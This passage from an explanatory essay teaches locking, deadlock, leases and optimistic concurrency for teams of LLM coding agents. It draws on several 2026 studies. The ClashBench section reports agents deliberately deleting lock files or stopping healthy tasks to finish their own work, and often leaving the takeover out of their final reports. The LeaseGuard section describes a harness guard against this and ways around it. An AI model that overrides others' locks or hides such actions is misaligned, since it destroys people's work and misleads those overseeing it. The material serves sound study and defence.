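    else:      sleep until another agent signals, then try again

signal(s):
    s = s + 1                (one indivisible step)
```

An agent calls wait before its critical step and signal after it. The semaphore's counter starts at the number of agents that may run the step at once, so a semaphore that starts at one works as a lock. Suppose three agents share a $100 refund budget. Agents A and B each want to pay $80, and agent C wants to pay $15.

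| Step | What happens | Counter afterwards | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1 | $100 |
| 1 | A calls wait and enters | 0 | $100 |
| 2 | B and C call wait and go to sleep | 0 | $100 |
| 3 | A reads $100 and pays $80 | 0 | $20 |
| 4 | A calls signal; B wakes and enters | 0 | $20 |
| 5 | B reads $20, refuses the refund and calls signal; C wakes and enters | 0 | $20 |
| 6 | C reads $20, pays $15 and calls signal | 1 | $5 |

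In steps 4 and 5, the counter rises to one and drops back to zero as the next agent enters. Dijkstra's definition does not specify which sleeping process goes next. If B had entered before A, B's customer would have received the $80. The budget is safe in either order, but a team that cares who goes first also needs a queue.

Dijkstra wanted waiting processes to sleep because earlier solutions kept them busy repeatedly checking shared variables. This kind of waiting is even more wasteful for a language model, because an agent that keeps checking whether a file is free makes a model call each time and fills its context with the answers. A harness can instead delay the result of the agent's tool call until the lock is free, so the agent uses no tokens while it waits.

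### Why the test and the subtraction must be indivisible

If wait read the counter in one step and lowered it in another, A and B could both read 1 before either changed it. Each would then set it to 0 and enter, which is the same flaw the semaphore was meant to prevent in the budget.

Signal can lose an addition in the same way as the shared counter that ended at 11 instead of 12. If two agents leave but the semaphore's counter records only one departure, the semaphore admits one fewer agent at a time until somebody resets the counter.

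An agent can't build an indivisible operation out of two tool calls. If it lists a folder to see whether a lock file exists and then creates one, another agent can create the same file between the two calls. The UT Austin slides instead use the command mkdir, which in one operation creates a folder or fails if the folder already exists. When two agents run it at once, one creates the folder and the other gets an error.

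Databases use a lock manager for this, a program that keeps a table of which transactions hold each lock and which are waiting for it. Bernstein and Newcomer (2001) write in *Locking*, a textbook chapter, that the manager completes each request for an item before starting the next one for that item. A request should take only about a hundred machine instructions, or the manager becomes a bottleneck.

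### Limits of three and zero

A semaphore that starts at three admits three agents at a time, which is useful for capping load. If a test server can handle three test runs at once and ten agents want to use it, seven of them wait.

A semaphore with a limit above one doesn't give any agent exclusive use. If a semaphore with a limit of three guarded a $100 refund budget, three agents could each read the full balance and then pay $80, leaving the budget at −$140. A team may therefore need a semaphore with a limit of three for the test server and a separate lock for each file that its agents change.

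Starting a semaphore at zero makes one step wait until another has finished. In Dijkstra's example, a computer prepares images for a card punch, and the punch can't start on an image before it exists. The punch calls wait before it takes an image, and the computer calls signal after it adds one. The agents that moved a customer database to the wrong server needed the same arrangement. Agent C would call wait before starting the move, and agent B would call signal after reviewing the plan.

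### Read locks and write locks

Agents that only read a file don't interfere with each other, so a lock that admits one reader at a time wastes time. Databases therefore use two kinds of lock. Any number of tasks can hold a read lock on the same item, but while one task holds a write lock, no other task can read or write that item. Yang and colleagues think this suits teams of agents, which read often and can usually do so at the same time.

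Read and write locks cause trouble when an agent reads a file first and decides to change it later. Suppose A and B both hold read locks on billing.py, and each then requests a write lock. Each must wait for the other to release its read lock, but neither can safely do so, because the file might then change before that agent saves its edit.

Bernstein and Newcomer describe two remedies. A task can take the write lock from the start, which keeps readers out the whole time, or it can take an "update lock", which lets others read but can be held by only one would-be writer at a time. The update lock looks better for agents, since teammates could keep reading billing.py during the two minutes one agent takes to design its change. That agent would need to keep readers out only while saving, though it would first have to wait for current readers to finish.

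### Should an agent lock a file or a function?

Yang and colleagues give the example of utils.py, which contains the functions parse_config and validate_input. Two agents can edit these functions at the same time if agents lock single functions, but not if they lock whole files.

Smaller locks work only if the tools make equally small changes. If the editing tool saves the whole file, one agent can erase another's change even when each holds the lock on its own function. The tool has to replace just the locked function in the current version of the file.

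*Granularity of Locks and Degrees of Consistency in a Shared Data Base* (Gray, Lorie et al., 1976) describes the choice of lock size as a trade-off between concurrency and overhead. Large locks add little overhead but block work that could have run safely. Small locks block less, but a task that reads tens of thousands of records needs tens of thousands of locks, and an agent that searches a whole code repository has the same problem.

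Databases can combine large and small locks. Before a task locks a small item, it puts an "intention lock" on the larger item that contains it. If A wants to change parse_config, it marks utils.py as "contains a change in progress" and then locks the function. C can add a similar mark and lock validate_input, because two intention locks don't conflict. But an agent that wants to lock all of utils.py must wait until both marks are gone.

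Locks on existing items also don't cover items created later. Eswaran, Gray and colleagues (1976), in *The Notions of Consistency and Predicate Locks in a Database System*, call such items phantoms. The trial deployment in the Kubernetes case was one. Even if agent A had locked all three deployments it planned to repair, agent B could still have created a fourth from the bad image. Eswaran and colleagues propose locking a description instead, such as "every deployment on the wrong image", so that the lock covers new items that match. A simpler but coarser option is to lock the whole list of deployments so that no one can add to it.

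### Two-phase locking

Locking each item before touching it isn't enough. Suppose server.yaml and client.yaml contain the same timeout, and the two values must always match. Agent A adds ten seconds to both, and agent B doubles both. (Eswaran and colleagues use the same arithmetic with database entries.)

| Step | Agent A | Agent B | Server | Client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 20 | 20 |
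| 1 | Locks server.yaml, writes 30, releases it | | 30 | 20 |
| 2 | | Locks both files, doubles both values, releases both | 60 | 40 |
| 3 | Locks client.yaml, writes 50, releases it | | 60 | 50 |

Each agent locked every file before changing it, but the values no longer match. If A had gone first, both would be 60, and if B had gone first, both would be 50. A's mistake was to release server.yaml before locking client.yaml.

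Two-phase locking forbids this. A task must take all its locks in the first phase, before it releases any in the second. Under this rule, A would have locked client.yaml before releasing server.yaml. B could then have doubled the server value to 60, but it would have had to wait for A to write 30 in client.yaml before doubling that value too.

The reason this works follows from the arrows used to test whether a run is serializable. An arrow from A to B means that A touched something first and B then touched it in a conflicting way. Since B needed a lock that A had held, A must have released a lock before B took one. Suppose there is also an arrow from B to A, which would make a cycle. Then the steps must have happened in this order:

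1. A released a lock.
2. B took that lock.
3. B released a lock. (B follows the rule, so it took all its locks before this.)
4. A took that lock.

A has now taken a lock after releasing one, which the rule forbids. The same argument works for a cycle of any length. So if every task follows the rule, the run has no cycles, and a run without cycles is serializable.

A single agent that writes without a lock can break the guarantee. Eswaran and colleagues also show that any task that breaks the two-phase rule can clash with some other task, even one that follows the rule. A looser rule may be enough when all the tasks are known in advance, but developers rarely know what a team of agents will do.

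Messages can break the guarantee too, because the proof holds only if tasks affect each other solely through things they lock. Suppose A is partway through changing a timeout and messages the new value to B. B writes it into the manual and finishes. A then reads the manual. A must come before B because B used A's message, but also after B because A read what B wrote. No serial order satisfies both, even though A and B locked every file correctly. If A then abandons the change, the manual lists a timeout that never took effect.

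Agents in a team message each other constantly, so this gap matters more for them than for most database programs. Bernstein and Newcomer recommend sending such messages through shared data that the locks cover. B can also safely use A's output once A has finished.

In practice, databases hold every lock until the task ends, because they can't predict whether it will request another. A harness can't predict what an agent will need next either. An agent that reads a popular file at the start of a half-hour task could block every writer until it finishes, which is one reason Lyu and colleagues think ordinary locks suit agents poorly.

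### Deadlock

Suppose A has locked server.yaml and wants client.yaml, while B has locked client.yaml and wants server.yaml. Neither can continue, and neither will release what the other needs. Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani (1971), in *System Deadlocks*, list four conditions that must all hold for this to happen:

| Condition | In the example | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual exclusion | Only one agent at a time can hold each file | Let agents share the file |
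| Holding while waiting | A keeps server.yaml while it waits for client.yaml | Make each agent request all its locks at once |
| No preemption | Nobody can take server.yaml away from A | Make A give up its locks when a request fails |
| Circular wait | A waits for B, and B waits for A | Make every agent take locks in the same order |

Agents can't share a file while one of them is changing it, so the first condition usually has to stay. Requesting every lock at once leaves files locked long before an agent uses them, and an agent often doesn't know which files it will need. Giving up locks when a request fails is convenient only if the agent can easily save and resume its work, because otherwise it loses minutes of progress.

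Locking files in a fixed order prevents the circular wait. Suppose the team numbers its files, and an agent that holds a file may only ask for one with a higher number. A holds file 1 and waits for file 2, B holds file 2 and waits for file 3, and C holds file 3. To close the circle, C would have to wait for file 1, but C isn't allowed to ask for a lower number. A longer chain of agents can't form a circle either, because each agent waits for a file with a higher number than the one it holds.

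In the example with two settings files, alphabetical order would work. Both agents would have to lock client.yaml first, so whichever agent tried second would wait without holding anything the other needed.

The drawback is that an agent may discover halfway through its work that it needs an earlier file. It then has to release its later locks and start over. For the same reason, database products usually don't impose an order. They let deadlocks happen and then break them. Bernstein and Newcomer describe two ways to find one:

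- A timeout assumes that any task that has waited too long, such as 15 seconds, is in a deadlock. The software cancels that task and starts it again.
- A waits-for graph has an arrow from each waiting task to the task that holds the lock it wants. A cycle in the graph is a deadlock, and the software cancels one of the tasks in it.

A 15-second timeout would be far too short for agents, since a working agent can hold a lock for minutes while its model generates a response. The wait-for graph works at any speed because it shows a deadlock as a cycle of tasks waiting for each other, however long they have waited. Canceling the youngest task in the cycle ensures that the oldest always gets to finish. Typically, fewer than 1% of database transactions deadlock, but agents hold locks for much longer and lose more work when the software cancels them.

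A deadlock can also be a sign that two-phase locking is working, because it can stop a run that matches no serial order. It would have done so for the Kubernetes agents. Suppose they had used two-phase locking, with a lock on the list of deployments as well as on each deployment. A would hold a read lock on the list, and B would hold one on the geo service. Each would then wait for the other, B to add its trial deployment to the list and A to repair geo. If the software canceled B, A could repair geo, and B would start again and copy the right image.

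The best-known deadlock puzzle is Dijkstra's dining philosophers. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbors, and each needs two forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left, nobody can pick up a second one. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) gave the puzzle to language models. Teams running on Gemini 2.5 Flash deadlocked in 90% of 30 runs with the default instructions. They deadlocked in none of 20 runs when a paragraph told even-numbered philosophers to start with the fork on their right and odd-numbered ones with the fork on their left. The paper calls this resource ordering, although the rule depends on the seat and does not number the forks. It still prevents a circular wait, because the philosophers never all start on the same side.

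### When the holder dies or thinks too long

An agent that crashes while holding a lock never releases it. The usual remedy is a lease, which is a lock that expires after a set time. But the lock service can't distinguish a dead agent from a slow one. A short lease will expire while healthy agents are still working, but a longer lease keeps other agents blocked for longer after a crash.

*How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) explains that a slow lease holder is dangerous because it may write without detecting that its lease has expired and another process holds the new one. Checking the lease just before writing doesn't solve this, because a delay can come between the check and the write. Kleppmann mentions an incident at GitHub in which the network delayed data by about 90 seconds.

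The solution is a fencing token, a number that rises each time the lock service grants the lease. Every request to the storage system must include the token, and the storage system refuses any request whose token is lower than the highest it has received. Suppose a lease on billing.py lasts two minutes:

| Time | Event | Highest token received |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | A gets the lease with token 33 and reads the file | 33 |
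| 10:02 | The lease expires while A is still thinking | 33 |
| 10:03 | B gets the lease with token 34 and reads the file | 34 |
| 10:04 | B saves its change with token 34 | 34 |
| 10:05 | A tries to save with token 33, and storage refuses | 34 |

A has to read the file again and redo its change, but B's work is safe.

Both reads and writes need tokens. Suppose B had read the file at 10:03 without sending its token, and A had tried to save 30 seconds later. The highest token storage had received would still have been 33, so it would have accepted A's change, and B would have overwritten that change at 10:04. Kleppmann therefore recommends requiring the token on every access. The harness should attach the token for agents, since models sometimes copy version numbers incorrectly.

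Running the lock service on more machines does not remove the need for tokens. Redlock, a locking method for the Redis database, typically uses five servers, and a client holds the lock once at least three of them grant it. Suppose one client has the lock on servers A, B and C, and the clock on C jumps forward. C's copy expires early, and a second client can get the lock from C, D and E, so that a majority has granted the lock to each client. Redlock's designer disputed Kleppmann's criticism, but Kleppmann stood by it.

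Developers can reproduce this failure with a small demonstration that comes with etcd, a storage system that many programs use for coordination. In it, a client keeps running after its lease expires, and the storage program rejects its late request.

Tokens protect only systems that check them. An ordinary email service does not, so it will send a message from an agent whose lease expired an hour ago. It can therefore help to check the health of the agent holding a lease before another agent can take over. *LeaseGuard* (2026) proposes this for agents with privileged access, and also limits any override to a specific resource.

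How reliable a lock must be depends on what happens if it fails. Kleppmann distinguishes locks for correctness, whose failure can corrupt data, from locks for efficiency, whose failure only makes two workers do the same job. A simple lock is good enough for efficiency.

### Lock files in Anthropic's compiler project

The sixteen agents that built a C compiler for Anthropic used locks mainly for efficiency. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, 2026) describes a setup with no coordinating agent and no way for the agents to message each other. Each agent worked in its own container, an isolated software environment, with its own copy of the code, and shared its work through git, a tool that records versions of a project and merges changes from different people. A simple loop started a new session whenever an agent finished one.

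Each agent followed the same steps:

1. Choose a task and claim it by adding a text file to a shared folder, for example current_tasks/parse_if_statement.txt.
2. Send the claim to the shared repository, which git calls a push.
3. Do the work in its own copy.
4. Fetch the other agents' changes (a pull), merge them, push the result and delete the claim file.

When two agents claim the same task, git accepts only the push that arrives first. Suppose A and B both start from version X of the shared repository. A's push arrives first and moves the repository to version Y. Git then rejects B's push because it is based on X, which is no longer the latest version. Git compares the versions and updates the repository in one indivisible step, so the two pushes can't both succeed.

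After git refuses its push, B has to pull the new version to find out whether the task is taken, because A might have pushed something else. If A claimed a different task, git merges the two claims and B can push again. If A claimed the same one, git finds two conflicting versions of the claim file, and B picks another task.

This works only if the two files differ, because git would merge identical files without a conflict and both agents could then do the task. In the UT Austin slides' simplified version, each agent writes its own name in the file, so the files differ.

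Carlini doesn't mention an expiry time for claims. One agent accidentally killed the program running its own loop. If this happened mid-task, the agent's claim file would remain, and the task would look taken until someone deleted the file. Since the claims mostly prevented duplicate work, this would delay the task but not damage the code.

Merge conflicts remained frequent because each lock covered a task's name, not the files the task would change. An agent working on if-statements and another working on function definitions might both need to edit the same central file. They worked in separate copies, so they discovered the conflict only when they merged. The agents usually resolved these conflicts themselves, but near the end of the project new features often broke existing ones, and Carlini added stricter automatic tests to catch this. The project had no comparison run without locks,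 so how much duplicate work the locks prevented is unknown.

Anthropic has since built claiming into Claude Code. According to its manual, *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the software locks a file while an agent claims a task, so two agents can't claim the same task. It also prevents agents from claiming a task before the tasks it depends on are complete. These locks still don't cover the code the tasks change, and Anthropic advises against using a team when several agents would edit the same file.

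### Sixteen agents and one bug

The claims worked well while there were many separate problems. At first, each agent could pick a different test from the many that were failing. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent worked on getting it to compile a different small program, such as SQLite or Redis.

Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which was one huge task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' changes, so sixteen agents made no more progress than one.

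Better locks would not have solved this. A lock on the bug could have let one agent fix it without interference from the other fifteen, but they would have had nothing to do, because the next bug would appear only after the first was fixed.

Carlini's solution was a new test program that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, which was known to work, and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the selected files weren't causing the problem. If it failed, at least one of them was, and the agent could narrow the search by switching some of them back to GCC. If one file out of 64 was causing the problem, halving the group each time would find it in six rounds.

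Each agent tested a different selection, so the agents found different bugs in different files and could fix them in parallel. The claims were useful again because there were separate problems to claim.

Some failures appeared only when the agents' compiler handled two particular files together. Splitting a group of files in half can miss these failures, because the two files may land in different halves and each half then works. So the agents also had to test files in pairs, which is slower because there are many more pairs than files.

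## Do language-model agents follow locking rules?

Agents often break locking rules that they have to remember themselves, and a team that follows the rules can still spend most of its time waiting. Lock files worked well for Anthropic's compiler agents, but a similar trial at Cursor failed.

### Twenty agents and one coordination file

Cursor published two accounts of its trial in early 2026. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes a team of equal agents that coordinated through one shared file. Each agent checked the file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. Cursor put a lock on the file so that two agents couldn't claim the same task.

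The agents misused the lock in several ways:

- Some held it too long or never released it, so the others waited for no reason.
- Some failed while holding it.
- Some requested a lock they already held. With a simple lock, such an agent ends up waiting for itself.
- Some changed the file without taking the lock.

The first three mistakes waste time, but the fourth can damage the file, because a careless agent could erase another agent's claim, and two agents would then do the same task.

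The second account, Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases*, adds that more prompting did not help. Cursor also gave the agents a tool for waiting until another agent had finished, but they rarely used it. Cursor had moved its harness to OpenAI's models by then, so the agents probably ran on GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2.

### Misuse or plain waiting?

The lock slowed the team even when the agents used it correctly. Twenty agents did only as much work as two or three, according to the first account, or one to three, according to the second.

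Amdahl's law, which gives the maximum speedup from adding workers, can also be used to estimate roughly how much of the work happened under the lock. If n agents work S times as fast as one, the share of the work they do one at a time is about f = (n/S − 1)/(n − 1). With twenty agents and a speedup of two, f is 9/19, or about 47%.

The law assumes that nobody else works during the locked part. In Cursor's team, an agent that didn't need the file could carry on with its task. The limit is then simply that the lock can't be in use more than 100% of the time, which caps the speedup at 1/f. The two calculations give similar answers:

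| Twenty agents work as fast as | Share under the lock, Amdahl's law | Share under the lock, if others keep working |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 33% |
| 2 | 47% | 50% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

These shares are very high for a file that only lists who is doing what. An agent would reach them if it held the lock while it read the file, thought for a minute about which task to choose, and saved its claim. A tool that claimed a task in one operation would need the lock for only milliseconds. Even at a share of 1%, Amdahl's law would allow twenty agents to work almost 17 times as fast as one. Much of the waiting therefore probably resulted from how the agents used the lock, though Lin gives no timings to confirm this.

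The compiler project avoided the problem because it had a separate lock for each task, whereas every agent at Cursor needed the same file.

Cursor later gave up the shared file and assigned planning and coding to different agents, but some contention remained. Git and Rust's build tool, Cargo, also have shared locks, and Lin reports a slowdown when many agents ran the same git command at once.

### Five agents and five forks

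DPBench, the test built on Dijkstra's dining philosophers, measures deadlock under controlled conditions. Copies of one model play all the philosophers. At each step, a philosopher can grab its left fork, grab its right fork, release its forks or wait. If two reach for the same fork, the lower-numbered philosopher gets it. A philosopher that holds two forks at the end of a step eats and puts them down.

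A game counts as a deadlock if all the forks are taken and no philosopher has two. It also counts if the philosophers haven't eaten enough after 30 steps. Hasan and BusiReddyGari tested five models with five philosophers, and added a player that moves at random:

| Player | Games in each mode | Deadlock when all act at once | Deadlock when acting in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25% | 0% |
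| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 77% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90% | 0% |
| Random moves | 30 | 13% | 0% |

When all the philosophers act at once, none can see what the others are about to do. If they all reason alike, the game can deadlock on the first step. No model deadlocked less often than random moves did, although GPT-5.2's philosophers ate more often than those moving at random (0.45 meals per step compared with 0.30).

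Taking turns solved the problem for three of the five models, because each philosopher could see which forks were already taken. Claude Opus 4.5 waited too often, on about 36% of its moves compared with 11% for Gemini, and its games ran out of time with philosophers holding one fork each and never releasing it. Real agents are somewhere between the two modes, because they generate requests at the same time but those requests reach a lock one after another.

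The test also records a failure as soon as every philosopher holds one fork, which may not be a real deadlock because one of them might have put its fork down on the next step.

### Do messages and instructions help?

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tried to rescue Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that deadlocked most. They kept all the philosophers acting at once and changed either the messages or the instructions. The rule about which fork to take first was one of several changes that nearly or completely eliminated deadlock:

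| Change | Deadlock | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before each move | 87% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.56 |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% | 0.53 |
| Instruction to think about what the others will do | 5% | 0.59 |
| Instruction to sometimes wait before grabbing | 0% | 0.28 |
| Rule about which fork to take first | 0% | 0.73 |

In a single round, all the philosophers announce their plans at once, so none can react to the others' plans. Further rounds let them adjust. After three rounds, they did what they had announced 76% of the time, but this took four to five times as many model calls. The rule about forks took one paragraph and produced more meals.

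Increasing the table from five philosophers to ten cut Gemini's deadlock rate from 90% to 10% and Llama's from 77% to 17%. The paper's explanation is that the arrangement that causes deadlock becomes one of many. This fits the random player but probably not the models. If every philosopher chose independently, doubling the table would roughly square the deadlock rate, reducing the random player's 13% to 2% but Gemini's 90% only to 81%. Something about the larger game seems to have changed how the models played.

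The result also doesn't mean that bigger teams are safer, because a philosopher competes with only two neighbors at a table of any size, while every agent that joins a coding team may want the same central file.

In Hasan and BusiReddyGari's experiments, the protocol mattered a great deal, but so did the model. Under identical rules, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of its games and Gemini in 90%, a gap far too large to be chance. They nonetheless conclude that the protocol determines the outcome, not the model's capability.

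The results also seem to conflict with Cursor's experience that prompting didn't help, but the tasks were very different. A philosopher has four possible moves, sees the state of its forks before each move and finishes within 30 steps. Cursor's agents had to remember a lock during long programming sessions where locking was a side issue.

### A score that rewards doing nothing

A follow-up, *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, June 2026), tested newer models on a similar game. Five philosophers acted in turn for five rounds, in an order that changed each round. Unlike in the earlier game, eating took a turn of its own, so a meal needed three turns and each philosopher could eat at most once.

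They gave each game a single score:

score = D + 0.5T − 0.3V − 0.1I

- D is 1 if the game avoided deadlock and 0 if it did not.
- T is the number of meals divided by the total number of turns, which is 25 here.
- V is the variance of the number of meals per philosopher, a penalty for unequal shares.
- I is the share of moves that a philosopher spent waiting.

The meals in the next table follow from the published values of T.

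| Model | Deadlock | Meals per game | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10% | 2.6 | 0.87 |
| Grok 4.2 | 10% | 1.9 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 17% | 0 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 2.2 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 1.4 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 0.5 | 0.13 |

Mistral's philosophers never ate, yet they outscored those of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The formula can even lower a team's score when some of its philosophers eat. A team that handles forks for the whole game without eating, waiting or deadlocking scores 1.0. If two of the five philosophers eat, T adds 0.04 but the inequality term subtracts 0.072, so the score drops to 0.968. At least four philosophers have to eat before the team scores higher than one in which nobody eats. Tests of a locking scheme therefore need to count finished work as well as deadlocks.

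The newer models still deadlocked when taking turns, and GPT-5.4 did so in 16 of its 30 games. GPT-5.2 never deadlocked when taking turns, but it played a game with different rules and instructions, so these results don't show that models have become worse.

### Asking the agent or enforcing the rule

A developer can write a locking rule into an agent's instructions or build it into the harness. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TraceFix*, compared these options on 48 tasks, such as building software in parallel and running a laboratory. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a coordination plan for each task, and a model checker searched the plan for errors. (A model checker is a program that tries every possible order of steps, within set limits.) Teams running on the small model gpt-5-mini then carried out the tasks in four ways, with 432 runs of each:

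| How the team coordinated | Deadlock or livelock | Runs that met every objective | Lock violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software handled all locks and messages for the agents | 4.5% | 44.7% | 0 |
| Agents followed the plan, and software rejected undeclared locks and messages | 8.8% | 81.5% | 0 |
| Agents followed the plan from their instructions alone | 21.1% | 69.7% | 8 |
| Agents had only a chat room | 32.6% | 29.3% | 879 |

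In a livelock, agents keep acting but make no progress.

Agents given only instructions rarely broke a lock, with eight violations in about 30,000 tool calls, but they got stuck more often. Checking each request in software cut the rate of getting stuck by more than half. The strictest method got stuck least but finished fewer than half of its runs, because the software could not adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly. Enforcing the boundaries and letting the agents decide what to do within them worked best.

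The remaining deadlocks in the second row came from agents that took permitted steps in the wrong order. The software checked that an agent was allowed to use a lock, but not that it took its locks in the planned order. Xia and colleagues suggest tracking each agent's position in the plan so that the software can check the order too.

Enforcement also can't fix a bad plan. On 15 tasks with the same checks in place, teams got stuck in 31.1% of runs when the plan had failed the model checker and in 14.1% when it had passed. One faulty plan had a developer agent hold the code repository while waiting for the build server, and another agent hold the build server while waiting for the repository. None of the nine test runs with that plan deadlocked, so ordinary testing would have missed the flaw.

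Claude Opus 4.6 produced a correct plan at the first attempt for all nine tasks that used only locks, including a dining philosophers problem with seven philosophers. Every plan that needed repair also involved messages between agents. Models can evidently order locks correctly, which suggests that a developer could have a strong model write the locking rule and ordinary software enforce it.

Enforcement mattered more for a weaker model. When gpt-5-nano replaced gpt-5-mini, the share of objectives completed fell by about 15 percentage points under the two methods in which software controlled the locks, and by 30 to 36 points under the other two. Stronger models may need enforcement less, but this experiment did not test any.

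*KISS Sorcar* (Sen, 2026) describes a coding assistant in which conventional software, rather than the model, controls the lock. Each task runs in its own copy of the code. To combine the results, the software locks the repository, switches to the right branch, sets aside the user's unsaved changes, merges the agent's work and restores the user's changes. The lock prevents two tasks from mixing these steps. Because the model never requests the lock, it can't forget to release it, and no agent holds the lock while generating a response. Claude Code's software similarly locks a file while an agent claims a task.

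This works well when a programmer can write the steps in advance. It's harder to apply when only the agent knows which files belong together and how long it will need them.

### When an agent pushes the holder aside

An agent that finds a resource locked can also remove the lock or stop the program that holds it. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 17 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and several versions of GPT-5.6. (This is a different group from the Xie and colleagues who modeled the spread of false claims.) In each of 268 cases, a healthy task was already using something the agent's new task needed, such as a lock, a network port or a meeting room.

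In 44.5% of runs, the agent finished its own task but the existing task failed. This rate rose to 54.5% in cases that involved locks or leases. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest overall rate at 25.2%, and Qwen3.8-Max the highest at 61.2%. These are the most recent models in any of the experiments described here, so the problem persists in newer models.

In one run, Git reported that another process held its lock file. The agent wrote "Let me clear the lock file and try again", then deleted the lock and took over without checking whether the other process was still running. Deleting a lock file can be sensible, since a crashed program often leaves one behind and Git's error message suggests deleting it in that case.

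In 64.7% of runs, agents explicitly recognized that there was a conflict, and in 68.5% of those runs they deliberately interfered. Asking them to avoid affecting existing work lowered the overall rate of successful takeovers only from 44.5% to 38.2%. In 31.9% of the deliberate takeovers that succeeded, the agent's final report mentioned neither the conflict nor what it had done about it.

Xie and colleagues built every case around a conflict over an occupied resource and gave the agents enough privileges to take it. The percentages therefore describe what agents do when they encounter such a conflict, not how often they encounter one in ordinary work.

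### How LeaseGuard protects a healthy holder

*LeaseGuard*, from September 2026, puts a checking program between the agent and the resource. The program keeps a lease for each protected resource, which records the task that holds it, the person or account behind that task, an expiry time and a way to test whether the task is healthy. Suppose an agent wants to start a web server on a network port that another server is using, and asks to stop the other server. The program then takes these steps:

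1. It works out which resource the request would affect, so the agent can't avoid the check by using another name for the same thing.
2. It looks up the lease and tests the current holder. A holder that has crashed loses its protection.
3. It judges what the action would do to a healthy holder. Harmless actions go ahead, and actions that would only slow the holder down run under a limit if a safe one exists.
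4. It blocks a destructive action unless the agent has a one-time permission for that resource. It can then suggest an alternative, such as a different port, or tell the agent to wait.

The evaluation used 60 invented conflicts and two very small models, with 0.6 billion and 2 billion parameters. The table combines their results.

| Safeguard | Healthy holder displaced | New task finished, holder unharmed |
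|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 10.8% |
| Instruction to protect existing work | 73.3% | 21.7% |
| Ban on certain kinds of operation | 0% | 10.8% |
| Simple lock on each resource | 87.5% | 10.8% |
| LeaseGuard | 0% | 91.7% |

The simple lock made no difference because it only forced requests to go through the check one at a time. The existing task didn't hold the lock, so the newcomer's destructive request went through when its turn came. A lock held by the existing task for its whole job and enforced by the harness would have kept the newcomer out.

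Unlike the other safeguards, LeaseGuard could also offer the model a list of safe alternatives after blocking a request and let it choose again. This happened in 81 of the 120 trials and led to a safe finish in 73 of those 81. The checks alone explain why the existing tasks survived, but letting the model choose again contributed a lot to the high completion rate. LeaseGuard's decision took less than a tenth of a millisecond on average, while the extra model call took between one and about three seconds.

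In an early version, an agent could pass itself off as the lock holder by giving the holder's task name. The later version also checks the account behind the task.

A second weakness was that LeaseGuard tests the holder's health only while the lease is valid. If a healthy task misses a renewal, its lease expires and another agent can destroy its work. *LeaseGuard* recommends reliable renewal or a health check before treating an expired lease as void. The program also can't block requests that bypass it, so an agent with direct access to the command line could still delete Git's lock file.

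## Must agents wait, or can conflicts be caught and repaired?

Agents usually don't have to wait. Software can let them all work at once, catch a conflict when it happens, and have the affected agent redo or repair its work. Waiting is still necessary before an action that nobody can undo, such as sending an email. Which approach is more efficient depends on how often agents conflict and how much work each conflict destroys.

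### Working first and checking at the end

Optimistic concurrency control lets a task run without locks and looks for conflicts just before its changes take effect. H. T. Kung and John Robinson described it for databases in 1981. It has three steps:

1. The task runs. The software records the version of everything the task reads and keeps its changes in a private copy.
2. When the task finishes, the software checks whether anything it read has changed in the meantime.
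3. If nothing has changed, the software publishes all the task's changes at once. Otherwise it throws the private copy away and the task starts again.

Like taking a lock, checking and publishing must be one indivisible operation. Suppose agent A is adding a discount rule to billing.py while agent B fixes a bug in it:

| Time | Event | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | A and B both read the file | 7 |
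| 10:01 | B saves the bug fix, and the check passes | 8 |
| 10:02 | A tries to save, but its work is based on version 7, so the software refuses | 8 |
| 10:04 | A has read version 8 and written the rule again, and the check passes | 9 |

If A had held a lock, B would have waited until 10:02. Without the lock, B saves immediately, but A loses two minutes of work. The agents can't deadlock, because neither holds anything the other needs. Each refusal means another change went through, so the team makes progress even if one agent keeps being refused.

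### Why starting again costs an agent so much

A database transaction takes a few milliseconds, so rerunning it after a conflict causes no noticeable delay. Restarting an agent means paying for all its tokens again and may discard minutes or hours of work. Lyu and colleagues point out that agents are also more likely to fail the conflict check, because they read so widely that many unrelated changes count as conflicts.

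Retries add up quickly when many agents compete for the same record. Khan measured this with S-Bus, a server that applies optimistic control to agents' shared records. If a share r of attempts fails, and failures are independent, the chance of success within k attempts is 1 − r^k. The last two columns are calculated with that formula.

| Agents writing to one record | Attempts refused | Success within five attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
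|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65.0% | 88% | 7 |
| 8 | 78.8% | 70% | 13 |
| 16 | 85.6% | 54% | 20 |

For sixteen agents and five attempts, the S-Bus paper gives 47%, but its own formula gives 54%. Twenty attempts would take a database 40 milliseconds at two milliseconds each, but an agent 40 minutes at two minutes each. Khan recommends allowing at least twice as many attempts when conflicts come in bursts.

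Optimistic control also needs a private copy, and many live systems don't allow one. An agent repairing a Kubernetes cluster has to apply a change and watch the result before deciding what to do next. It can't do this if the change stays hidden until the task ends.

### Refusing a save without discarding the work

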